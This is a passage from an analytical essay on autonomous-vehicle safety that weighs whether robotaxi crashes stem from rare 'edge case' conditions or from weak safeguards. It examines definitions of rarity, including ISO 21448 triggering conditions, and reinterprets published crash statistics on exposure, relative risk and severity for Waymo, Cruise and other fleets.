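Koopman goes further and claims that every self-driving incident in the news is a failure of one of these four conditions. That claim is too broad. Avride's car ran into the back of a turning pickup at 3 mph. A robotaxi should be able to stop behind a pickup without asking a person for help, since one that had to ask during such manoeuvres would need a driver. The crash is therefore a poor fit for the four conditions, even though one could call it a failure to ask for help in time.

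### The reply from the rare-state view

Supporters of the rare-state view can accept nearly all of this and still argue that rare states are the underlying problem. Safeguards act mostly when something unusual has happened, so they are rarely used. In Bishop and Bloomfield's terms, a safeguard is tested only when it is needed, however many miles of ordinary driving the system completes.

Suppose an emergency that calls on a particular safeguard arises once per million miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles will test the safeguard about ten times. If it works all ten times, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row, or 300 million miles. A fleet could therefore drive many uneventful miles without anyone learning how badly Uber's one-second braking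 pause or Cruise's pullover after a collision would work in an emergency.

Rare conditions can also disable several safeguards at once. The Cruise software lost track of the woman just before the car hit her, which delayed the braking and then contributed to the decision to pull over. In the formula, such a shared failure raises the chance that every safeguard fails, partly because the condition is rare.

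The system view's best answer is that engineers can test a safeguard without waiting for the rare condition that triggers it. They can place a dummy under a car on a test track, or send a truck's computer an old command, as often as they like. One safeguard can also cover many triggers. In Koopman's example, a car that faces 100,000 kinds of surprise still meets one about every million miles after a billion miles of testing and fixing. A safeguard that stopped nine in ten surprises from causing harm would raise the distance between harmful ones to about 10 million miles, even if nobody had identified any of them.

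A safeguard strong enough to cover every rare state may be unusable in ordinary traffic. The simplest general safeguard is to stop and wait for a person, but a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Braking for every uncertain detection would cause rear-end collisions, which is partly why developers suppress false alarms.

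### Would removing the trigger have been enough?

One way to compare the explanations is to ask what would have happened in each incident without the trigger, and what would have happened with the missing safeguard.

| Incident | Without the trigger | With the missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | If the software had recognised a crossing pedestrian early, the car could have slowed in time | An attentive operator would probably have avoided or softened the crash; Volvo's braking avoided it in 17 of 20 simulations |
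| TuSimple | With the computer properly started, no swerve | A lock on engagement, an age check on commands or a steering limit would have prevented the crash |
| Cruise, first impact | If the Nissan had not hit the woman, no impact | Braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided it |
| Cruise, dragging | If she had not been under the car, no dragging | Waiting for a person to check would have prevented it, but not the first impact |
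| Austin | If the software had been certain about the bus, no question to the assistant | A correct answer would have kept the car stopped; no physical harm occurred in any case |

In every row, removing either the rare condition or the weak safeguard would probably have changed the outcome, so the comparison can't show which one was the cause. Fixing the safeguard, however, would usually have helped in more situations. Teaching Uber's software about jaywalkers would have helped with jaywalkers, but keeping Volvo's braking switched on would also have helped with other pedestrians and cyclists that the software misjudged. TuSimple could train its crews to wait for the computer, but an age check would stop an old command regardless of why it was still there. Austin is the exception, because a car that reliably recognised the bus's signals would not have needed the assistant, and better recognition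 would have helped at every school bus.

These cases favour the system view partly because of how investigators work. The NTSB looks for safeguards to recommend, and it can probably find missing ones at any company that has had an accident. Nobody looks as closely at companies with equally weak safeguards whose cars have not yet hit anyone. To test the view fairly, researchers would need to know how often each kind of emergency arose and how often the safeguards contained it. Companies could count many of the contained emergencies from their own driving logs, but most of them don't appear in crash reports.

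## What "rare" means and whether the claim can be tested

People can agree on the facts of a crash and still disagree about whether the conditions were rare. Tech Brew, judging by what happens on the road, considers school buses too common to count as edge cases. But robotaxis' trouble with them fits Koopman's definition of an edge case, which depends on what is in the training data, because he attributes such mistakes to too little training.

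### Three meanings of "rare"

A condition is rare on the road if it takes up a small share of driving. Waymo used this meaning when it assembled *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public collection of 4,021 short recordings of driving situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03%. If that figure is a share of driving time, it equals about one second per hour. Rarity in this sense depends on place and date. Electric scooters were new to city streets when companies introduced them, but *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that something new is not necessarily rare.

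A condition can also be rare in the training data even if it is common in the world. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as a new sample whose probability under the training data is close to zero. The sample may show an unfamiliar object in a familiar scene, or the whole image may look different, as in fog. Fog stops being a corner case if the developer adds enough foggy images to the training data, so whether a scene is a corner case can depend on the version of the software.

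Finally, a condition may lie outside what the designers specified. The safety standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) notes that "designed" in "operational design domain" means "specified". A specification may leave out a condition because the company chose to exclude it, as many have excluded snow, or because nobody thought of it. The standard gives the example of an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, so the system can't process it properly.

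Four conditions show how far the meanings diverge. Companies seldom publish what their training data contain, so the middle column is partly guesswork.

| Condition | Rare on the road? | Rare in the training data? | Outside the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Yes, in most places | Probably | Depends on whether the designers excluded or planned for standing water |
| Stopped school bus | No, on school days | Possibly, if the fleet drove mostly outside school hours | No, because traffic law covers it |
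| Pedestrian crossing mid-block | No, in cities | Probably not, in city data | Yes for Uber's car in Tempe, whose software made no allowance for it |
| Low sun | No, in places with clear skies | Yes, if the fleet recorded mostly around midday | Usually not |

Flooded roads and school buses have both led to recalls of robotaxi software, and someone counting "recalls for rare conditions" could include both, one or neither.

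The arguments for the rare-state view don't all use the same sense of "rare". The test-and-fix argument is about rarity on the road, and the machine learning argument is about rarity in the training data. If low sun is common on the road but rare in the training data, a crash in low sun would count against the first argument and support the second. On the system view, the specification matters most, because a company can keep its cars out of conditions it has excluded but not out of conditions it never considered.

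### Koopman's definition

In his 2026 essay, Koopman defines edge cases as things that the training data under-represent or lack. They may be common things that happened to be absent where the fleet collected its data, such as heavy parkas in summer or ice cream trucks in winter. He also writes that a self-driving car that makes a mistake "has by definition encountered an edge case", unless its equipment was defective.

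Koopman complains that companies use "edge case" to excuse an embarrassing news story, as if a rare problem were a small one. His definition is a useful rule for engineers because it requires the company to reduce the risk on the road and repair the cause the first time a problem appears, even if nobody was hurt. Engineers also have to consider how the software perceives a scene. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), which Koopman wrote with two colleagues, gives the example of a light haze that a person would hardly notice but that could make perception fail.

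The definition is useless as a basis for statistics. Suppose a fleet's software causes 100 crashes while its equipment is working properly. In 90 of them the car hits a stopped vehicle in daylight, and in the other 10 it hits an overturned lorry in fog. All 100 are edge cases, and they still would be if the numbers were reversed. The claim that accidents cluster in edge cases is therefore true of any fleet, whatever its crash reports contain, and Avride's 3 mph collision with a turning pickup would also confirm it.

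Koopman adds in a footnote that he believes the statement is true, though some people might object, so he may also mean that every such mistake is caused by too little training on something. That claim could be false, because Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking was a rule that engineers wrote on purpose, and no amount of training data would have removed it. Koopman could call the pause an equipment defect, but "equipment" would then cover much of the software. He could also say that any car that errs was under-trained, even one that had seen a million stopped pickups, but then "under-trained" would only mean that the car had made a mistake.

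The 2019 definition has a milder form of the same problem. It defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention, so it excludes rare situations that the system handles without special work. Someone who counts only the rare situations that cause trouble will find that cars do badly in them. The definition by Ouyang and colleagues also has this problem, because it depends on whether a small perturbation makes the network err.

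Schmidt and colleagues avoid this circularity by defining corner cases without reference to the network's performance. A car can drive safely through one of their corner cases or crash in a scene that its training data covered thoroughly, so the claim that accidents cluster in rare conditions could turn out to be false. They also criticise definitions based on examples as subjective. One published scheme lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sold systems that drove the car only in traffic jams.

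Their definition is hard to apply. An outsider would need the training data as they stood on the day of the crash. Someone also has to decide how close to zero counts as rare, and what counts as the same scene. If images are compared pixel by pixel, almost every new camera image differs from all those in the training data.

### Enough detail makes any accident unique

How rare an event is also depends on how it is described in words. The Tempe crash involved a person crossing a road, which happens constantly. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, after dark, while pushing a bicycle. Each detail makes the event rarer, and a few more would make it unique. The same is true of every moment in which the car drove past someone safely. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any single event belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that its probability depends on which class one picks.

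Each side can therefore choose a description that suits it. "The car failed to stop for a pedestrian" makes Tempe an everyday failure, and "the car met a woman walking a bicycle across an unlit stretch of a multi-lane road" makes it a freak event, even before anyone checks whether the second description is accurate. (The road had street lighting.)

Even an honest investigator can go wrong by looking for unusual details after a crash. Suppose she checks 20 features of the scene, each present 5% of the time and independent of the others, and calls a crash rare if at least one of them was present. The chance that a randomly chosen moment of driving qualifies is

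1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

About 64% of crashes would count as rare even if none of the features affected safety. This figure is meaningful only when compared with the share of ordinary driving that meets the same test for rarity.

Researchers have to settle the list of conditions, and how detailed its descriptions are, before anyone knows which drives ended in a crash. Waymo's 0.03% threshold partly meets this requirement, because it is based on how often a situation occurs and not on what the car did in it.

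### Hindsight and the news

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgements of what was foreseeable. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical episodes, and those who were told how an episode ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not. After a car hits a child outside a school, it seems obvious that a child might run out. Companies, however, have a motive to say that an accident could not have been foreseen. According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise tried to portray its car's dragging of a pedestrian as an unforeseeable freak event.

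Researchers could control for this by showing raters recordings that stop a few seconds before a crash, mixed with uneventful recordings from the same fleet. The raters would mark which conditions on a fixed list were present, without knowing which recordings came before a crash.

Databases built from news reports overrepresent strange incidents even before anyone rates them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection started in 2020, relies heavily on press coverage, and journalists are more likely to report a robotaxi stuck in wet concrete than a dented bumper. If a fleet has 1,000 crashes, 50 of them strange, and journalists cover 60% of the strange ones but only 2% of the rest, the database will hold 30 strange crashes and 19 ordinary ones. Strange crashes would then make up 61% of the database but only 5% of the fleet's crashes. Compulsory reporting, such as NHTSA's, largely avoids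 this bias.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, which ISO considers especially relevant to machine learning. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic and software faults. ISO 21448 seldom uses the word "rare". Its central term is "triggering condition", a specific condition of a scenario that activates a weakness in the system and so sets off a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The weakness is either a gap in the specification or a technical limit, such as a sensor's range.

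This definition does not depend on how often a condition occurs. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists unusual road users as triggering conditions, but also weather and light glare. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) analyses a crash triggered by an ordinary bend in the road. The car's radar has too narrow a field of view for bends, so it detects a slower vehicle ahead too late, and the car brakes too late to avoid hitting it. An engineer can analyse this crash fully without deciding whether it was an edge case.

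The standard also divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) gives an example with simulated obstacle layouts. If a layout makes the navigation software violate a safety limit, the paper's tool flags it as an area 3 scenario. The scenario moves to area 2 once engineers have recorded it, and to area 1 once they have found a repair and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

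It is often more useful to ask whether the hazard behind an accident was already known than whether the conditions were rare. When the Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, Waymo had already announced a recall over the same behaviour. The scenario was therefore in area 2, because the company had found the problem but not yet solved it. An accident in area 3 suggests that the developer failed to find the hazard or was unlucky, and the remedy is a wider search.

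The scheme has weak points. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) notes that the standard lists factors to consider but gives no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions. Koopman and Widen object that the standard assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. "Unknown" means unknown to the developer, so a company could claim after a crash that it had never thought of the scenario, and only dated records would show otherwise.

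A condition is called a "triggering condition" because it causes trouble, so the term may seem as circular as Koopman's edge case. ISO therefore calls it a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established its effect. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes how to establish that effect in simulation. Engineers select a condition, such as reduced visibility or a slippery road, and run tests with and without it. They drop the word "potential" only if the system performs worse with the condition.

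### A version of the claim that could be false

The same order of work, with conditions first and results second, turns the rare-state view into something that crash records could contradict. It then has two parts:

1. Among conditions defined in advance, the accident rate per mile rises as a condition's share of miles falls.
2. The conditions below a stated share of miles together account for most of the harm, on a stated measure such as serious injuries.

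Testing the first part requires grouping rare conditions, because each one alone produces too few crashes to measure. In a fleet that drives 100 million miles and has three crashes per million, a condition present for 0.03% of the miles covers 30,000 miles. It would produce about 0.1 crashes at the normal rate and about one at ten times that rate, too few to tell the two rates apart. A hundred such conditions that never overlap cover 3 million miles and would produce about 9 crashes at the normal rate or 90 at ten times that rate. The comparison should also include human drivers in the same conditions, because ice is dangerous to everyone and a higher crash rate on ice is weak evidence about learned software.

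Obtaining the miles is the hard part. Under ISO 21448, companies are already expected to think in rates. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard's worked example for automatic emergency braking, in which false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by people. The benchmark is the total distance all vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of such collisions. That works for driving as a whole, but for individual triggering conditions, *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) concludes that engineers need new kinds of statistics and will have to use existing traffic, crash and weather data in new ways.

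Either part of the claim can be true without the other, as three hypothetical fleets show.

| Fleet | Miles in rare conditions | Accident rate there, compared with elsewhere | Harm per accident there, compared with elsewhere | Share of harm from rare conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10 times | Equal | 17% |
| B | 10% | Equal | 10 times | 53% |
| C | 60% | Equal | Equal | 60% |

Fleet A follows the pattern of the earlier heavy-rain example, with five-sixths of the harm in common conditions. In fleet B, accidents are no more frequent in rare conditions but are more severe, so rare conditions account for most of the harm. Fleet C's list of rare conditions is so long that at least one is present for most of its driving. It therefore meets the second part of the claim even though rarity has no effect on its safety. The share of harm that occurs in rare conditions is evidence for the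 rare-state view only if it is well above the share of miles driven in them.

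## What crash statistics show when exposure is considered

Most studies of ADS crashes count how many happened under each condition, and they usually find that most happened in clear weather and daylight. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) examined 145 crashes of automated cars in San Francisco from December 2019 to November 2022, all with a test driver aboard. The weather was clear in 91.7% of the crashes, and the automated car was stopped in half of them. The paper's text says 78.3% happened in daylight, but its table lists 99 of 145, or 68.3%.

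*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of 1,477 separate automated driving system (ADS) crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, counted after merging duplicate federal reports. For human drivers, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) used about 35,000 crashes from California's statewide collision database.

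| Condition | ADS tests in San Francisco (145 crashes) | ADS crashes, federal reports (1,477) | Human drivers in California (about 35,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 91.7% | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Cloudy | 4.8% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Rain | 2.8% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| Daylight | 68.3% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Dark, with street lights | 27.6% | 33.8% | 27.5% |
| Dawn or dusk | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.9% |

The three columns mostly reflect when and where cars drive, so the ADS columns are not good evidence for the ordinary-traffic view. The same reasoning applied to the human column would imply that people have no particular trouble with rain or darkness.

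Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, also found that crashes happened mostly in daylight and clear weather, based on 2,380 federal records up to July 2024. But they combined ADS crashes with crashes involving driver assistance, which people use largely on highways. Almost half of these crashes happened at 11 to 60 mph, whereas the ADS vehicle was stopped or parked in 54% of the crashes that Li and colleagues studied. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, states on a slide in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* that the presentation gives descriptive statistics and makes "no safety claims".

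### From crash share to relative risk

Let *s* be the share of a fleet's crashes that happen in some condition, and *e* the share of its miles driven in that condition. The crash rate in the condition is proportional to s/e, and the rate everywhere else to (1 − s)/(1 − e). Dividing the first by the second gives the relative risk:

relative risk = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [e ÷ (1 − e)]

Suppose 3% of a fleet's crashes happen at dawn or dusk. If the fleet drives 5% of its miles then, the risk per mile is about 0.6 times that of the rest of the day, so dawn and dusk are safer. If it drives only 1% of its miles then, the same crash reports would mean the risk is about 3 times that of the rest of the day.

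The formula can also be solved for the share of miles. For each condition in the sample that Li and colleagues used, the table below gives the share of miles at which the condition would be as dangerous as the rest of driving, three times as dangerous, or ten times as dangerous.

| Condition | Crashes (of 1,477) | Miles if equally dangerous | Miles if 3 times as dangerous | Miles if 10 times as dangerous |
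|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 54 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Dawn or dusk | 43 | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Work zone | 22 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Dark, no street lights | 18 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.12% |
| Earlier traffic incident | 10 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which column is right. A fleet could plausibly drive between 0.15% and 1.5% of its miles through work zones, so these crash counts could mean that its cars crash as often per mile in work zones as on other streets, or up to ten times as often.

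Together, the five conditions account for at most 147 crashes, or 10%, however dangerous they are per mile. If they were the only rare conditions, rare conditions could not account for most ADS crashes. But NHTSA's form has no box for a worker holding a stop sign or a child hidden behind an SUV, so a crash that a company reports as "clear, daylight, dry" may still have involved a rare condition.

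Comparing a fleet with human drivers does not remove the need for mileage, because the two may drive at different times. For a given condition, the odds of a crash falling in it (s ÷ (1 − s)) differ between two fleets by

ratio of crash odds = ratio of relative risks × ratio of mileage odds

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. It found that 41% of the more serious crashes of driverless Waymo cars happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers in the same areas. The odds that a crash happened in the dark were about 1.8 times as high for Waymo. Waymo's software may cope worse with darkness than people do, or its cars may have done more of their driving at night. Chen and Shladover note that driverless services in San Francisco ran more at night than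 Uber did. If the odds that a mile was driven in the dark were also 1.8 times as high for Waymo, darkness would raise the crash rate by the same factor for both. Teoh and colleagues had no data on mileage by lighting and warn against reading the shares as relative likelihoods.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

The best-known claim about conditions in which self-driving cars do badly comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding. They report that the odds of an accident were 5.25 times as high for automated driving systems as for human drivers at dawn or dusk, and 1.99 times as high when turning. In rain, the odds were 0.34 times as high.

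The study used a matched case-control design, a method from medicine. To find out what causes a disease, medical researchers pair each patient with similar people who don't have it and compare their past exposures. Here, the study matched each of 548 ADS crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven cars on the same type of road, at the same place or within about five miles, and on the same day of the week and time of day. A regression then estimated which features distinguished each ADS crash from the five matched to it.

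The controls in this design are also crashes, not uneventful drives, as Abdel-Aty and Ding state. Their figure of 5.25 is therefore a ratio of crash odds, and it doesn't mean that an ADS crashes five times as often as a person at dusk. Suppose a fleet crashed at a fifth of the human rate in daylight and at the human rate at dusk. If the fleet and human drivers drove the same share of their miles at dusk, the ratio would be 5, even though the fleet's crash rate was never higher than the human rate.

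The figure of 5.25 also has a problem. The supplement to Abdel-Aty and Ding's paper gives the share of the 548 ADS crashes that happened at dawn or dusk as 2.55%, which is 14 crashes. In the full human sample, the share was 4.89%. Comparing these shares directly gives a ratio of about 0.5, but the matched analysis gives 5.25. The supplement does not give the share among the 2,740 matched human crashes. For an unadjusted ratio of 5.25, only about 14 of those crashes could have happened at dawn or dusk, a tenth of the share in the full human sample.

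That result is surprising because the crashes were matched on time of day. Whether it is dusk depends almost entirely on the time and date, so the five human crashes matched to each ADS crash should mostly have happened in similar light. The remaining differences come largely from the season and from how the person filling in the form described the light. With 14 crashes, a few such differences can change the result a great deal. The published 95% interval, from 2.6 to 10.8, accounts for chance variation but not for this kind of error.

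Other estimates also changed greatly after matching. ADS cars were entering a traffic lane in 9% of their crashes and human drivers in 3%, a direct ratio of about 3.2, but the matched estimate is 0.27. For running off the road, the direct ratio is close to 1 and the matched estimate is 0.02. Matching and adjustment can legitimately change an estimate, but reversals this large need an explanation before anyone relies on the results.

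One possible explanation is that the human records mainly describe the car that hit the other, while the ADS records describe the automated car even when another car hit it. Only 0.16% of the human-driven cars are recorded as stopped before the crash, compared with 16.5% of the ADS cars, even though about 45% of the human crashes were rear-end collisions, in which the car in front is often stopped.

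That would also distort the comparison of turns. Before matching, cars were turning in almost the same share of ADS crashes (10.8%) as human ones (10.5%). Even if the matched figure of 1.99 is right, it does not support the rare-state view, because cars turn on nearly every trip. Dawn and dusk also occur every day, and are rare only compared with full daylight.

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that fast-changing light confuses cameras and that radar helps in rain. Both explanations are plausible, but the figure for rain would also be lower if operators parked their fleets in heavy rain. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas, an engineer at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, criticized the statistical approach for obscuring the specific technical problems behind the accidents.

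### Comparing crash types without mileage

Only a few operators publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that ADS vehicles and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 separate ADS crashes. Of these, 828 happened between 2021 and 2024, the years for which the national sample of police-reported human crashes was available. Most of the comparisons use the 576 crashes with nobody in the driver's seat, 79% of which involved Waymo vehicles.

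Jang used a language model to classify each crash from the company's narrative, following the federal coding scheme for crash types. Because companies report many bumps that human drivers would not report to the police, Jang filtered the ADS crashes in several ways. Some filters were based on injuries, towing and airbags, and others on whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang counted a difference as a finding only if it appeared under every filter.

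Two types of crash made up a smaller share of self-driving car crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the share was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. For crashes involving only one vehicle, it was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share.

The single-vehicle result is the firmer of the two. The language model found all 59 single-vehicle crashes that Jang could check against coded fields. It also wrongly labeled a few other crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its errors would make the difference larger. No coded field identifies turns across a path, so Jang tested that result by counting every crash in which either vehicle turned left or made a U-turn. These crashes still made up a smaller share of ADS crashes than of human crashes in the unweighted comparisons,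 but a larger share when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the places where ADS cars drive.

Shares of crash types can also mislead, because they must add up to 100%. If other drivers often run into the back of robotaxis, every other crash type makes up a smaller share, even if its rate per mile is unchanged. For example, a fleet that crashed three times as often per mile as human drivers, but had a third of their share of single-vehicle crashes, would hit lamp posts and kerbs just as often.

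Jang's result also seems to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's finding about turning, but as Jang points out, the two studies differ too much to compare directly. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted any turn by the vehicle in question, while Jang examined only one type of collision and limited the main comparison to driverless cars.

### Crash rates per mile

Adding mileage turns shares into rates, and the differences between companies become obvious. Chen and Shladover compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco:

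| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with test drivers | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless | 727,000 | 44 | about 61 |

Cruise's rate was about four times Uber's. Reporting may explain part of the gap, because driverless operators had to report even trivial contact, while Uber drivers may not have reported minor scrapes. Waymo and Cruise followed the same reporting rules, so those rules can't explain the gap between the two companies, and an average over "self-driving cars" would hide it. Waymo's 14 crashes are too few to show whether its rate is above or below the human drivers' rate, since they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles.

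Waymo's own researchers have published the most detailed comparisons. Kusano and colleagues reported that, over 7.1 million driverless miles, the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than for human drivers, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. In 2025 they extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Jang's summary, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. Both results are in the same direction as Jang's shares.

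Teoh and colleagues provide a later and more independent check, although they also relied on Waymo for the mileage. They read the narratives of 736 ADS crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, and at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each classification. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the crashes to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. The comparison excludes freeways, where those cars did not drive at the time.

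| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
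| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The table's rows for rear-ending another vehicle and for single-vehicle crashes matter most to the dispute between the rare-state and ordinary-traffic views, because they cover basic tasks such as stopping behind traffic and staying on the road. Two rear-end collisions in 50 million miles are what one would expect from a developer that has fixed its common failures. Avride's record looks very different, and nothing in the table applies to Avride or Tesla. The figure for cyclists rests on three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from much better than that of human drivers to much worse.

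The mix of cities where Waymo drove explains almost none of the difference between its crash rate and the human one. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, where its rate was 76% below the human rate, and San Francisco, where it was only 35% below. In Austin, where Waymo had two crashes, its rate was 3% above the human one. Weighting the human rate in each city by Waymo's mileage there lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to about 3.84 and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%.

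The mix of streets within each city might explain more of the difference. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, against 8% of the human crashes, though the limit was unknown for another 24% of the human crashes. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful human would be harder to beat. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey accordingly says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

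### Who struck whom

When mileage data are missing, traffic researchers can use a method called quasi-induced exposure. The driver in front usually did little to cause a rear-end collision, so the struck vehicles are roughly a random sample of traffic. If a fleet's cars make up 1% of the vehicles hit from behind, the fleet probably does about 1% of the driving. Dividing the number of times its cars rear-end another vehicle by the number of times they are rear-ended measures how prone they are to cause such crashes. For all human drivers together the ratio is 1, because every collision between two of them has one striking and one struck vehicle.

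For driverless cars in the more severe rear-end crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning the automated car was rear-ended about eight times for each time it rear-ended another vehicle. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was similar, at 0.14, but the interval was wider, from 0 to 0.45, because so few crashes remained.

The method fails if the automated car's driving style makes other drivers more likely to hit it. A robotaxi that often braked for no visible reason would be hit from behind more often per mile, which would make its ratio look better than it should. The rates found by Teoh and colleagues allow a rough check for Waymo. If its driving style had this effect, its cars should have been hit from behind more often per mile than human-driven cars. The measured rate was 40% lower, although the interval just includes no difference. This suggests that the ratio does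 not make Waymo look better than it should, at least for crashes serious enough to report.

Jang also looked at what the cars were doing at the moment of impact. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. When two vehicles on crossing roads collided, the figures were 20% and 0.4%. Driverless cars would produce this pattern if they stopped to let reckless drivers pass, but also if they stopped in the middle of junctions, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the percentages alone.

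In principle, quasi-induced exposure could also estimate how much a fleet drives in rare conditions. If others hit a fleet's cars from behind 100 times, 5 of them in heavy rain, the method would estimate that the fleet does 5% of its driving in heavy rain. If the fleet's cars hit others 20 times, 4 of them in heavy rain, then 20% of the crashes it caused happened there, and its relative risk in heavy rain compared with other conditions would be about 4.8. However, people also run into the car ahead more often in heavy rain, so the 5% estimate would be too high and the relative risk too low. Waymo's sample, which has two striking crashes, is far too small to make such an estimate.

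### Minor and serious crashes

Most ADS crashes in the federal data are minor. Of the 1,477 that Li and colleagues analysed, 90% involved no reported injury, and only 32 (2.2%) involved a moderate or worse one. Conclusions drawn from all crashes are therefore mainly about minor ones, and the counts published by Teoh and colleagues show that minor crashes are a poor guide to more serious ones.

| Share of ADS crashes in which… | Too minor to report to police (577) | Possibly reportable (159) |
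|---|---|---|
| the ADS vehicle was stopped | 64% | 38% |
| the ADS vehicle was going 11 mph or faster | 12% | 33% |
| a vehicle was backing into another | 15% | 4% |
| one vehicle hit another's side at a right angle | 2% | 16% |
| the ADS vehicle did the striking | 8% | 14% |
| the ADS vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor | 9% | 14% |

In serious crashes, the ADS vehicle was more often moving, and somewhat more often to blame, than in minor ones. The familiar picture of a robotaxi being bumped while it waits at a light fits the minor crashes better.

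Injury counts also need careful interpretation because a driverless car can be empty. Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of Waymo's 64 more serious crashes. Jang found a reported injury in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of comparable human ones. When someone was in the driverless car, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. They do reduce injuries, because they have no occupants to hurt, but this reduction doesn't show that the software avoids violent collisions.

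Towing is an even less reliable measure of severity. In Jang's full sample, only the ADS vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Operators also tow cars with little damage, for example when an impact has misaligned a sensor. If every tow counts, ADS cars appear to have ten times the human share of serious backing crashes. If only tows of the other vehicle count, no backing crashes remain in the sample.

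There are too few of the worst crashes to analyze their conditions statistically. Teoh and colleagues found six with serious injuries and none with a death. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict injury severity and report that its predictions of moderate or worse injuries depended more on the speed limit and operating context than its predictions of milder outcomes did. But the model's average success rate across the three injury classes was 38%, compared with 33% for guessing. It is physically plausible that speed affects injury severity, but the model adds little evidence that it does.

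### Other drivers' errors

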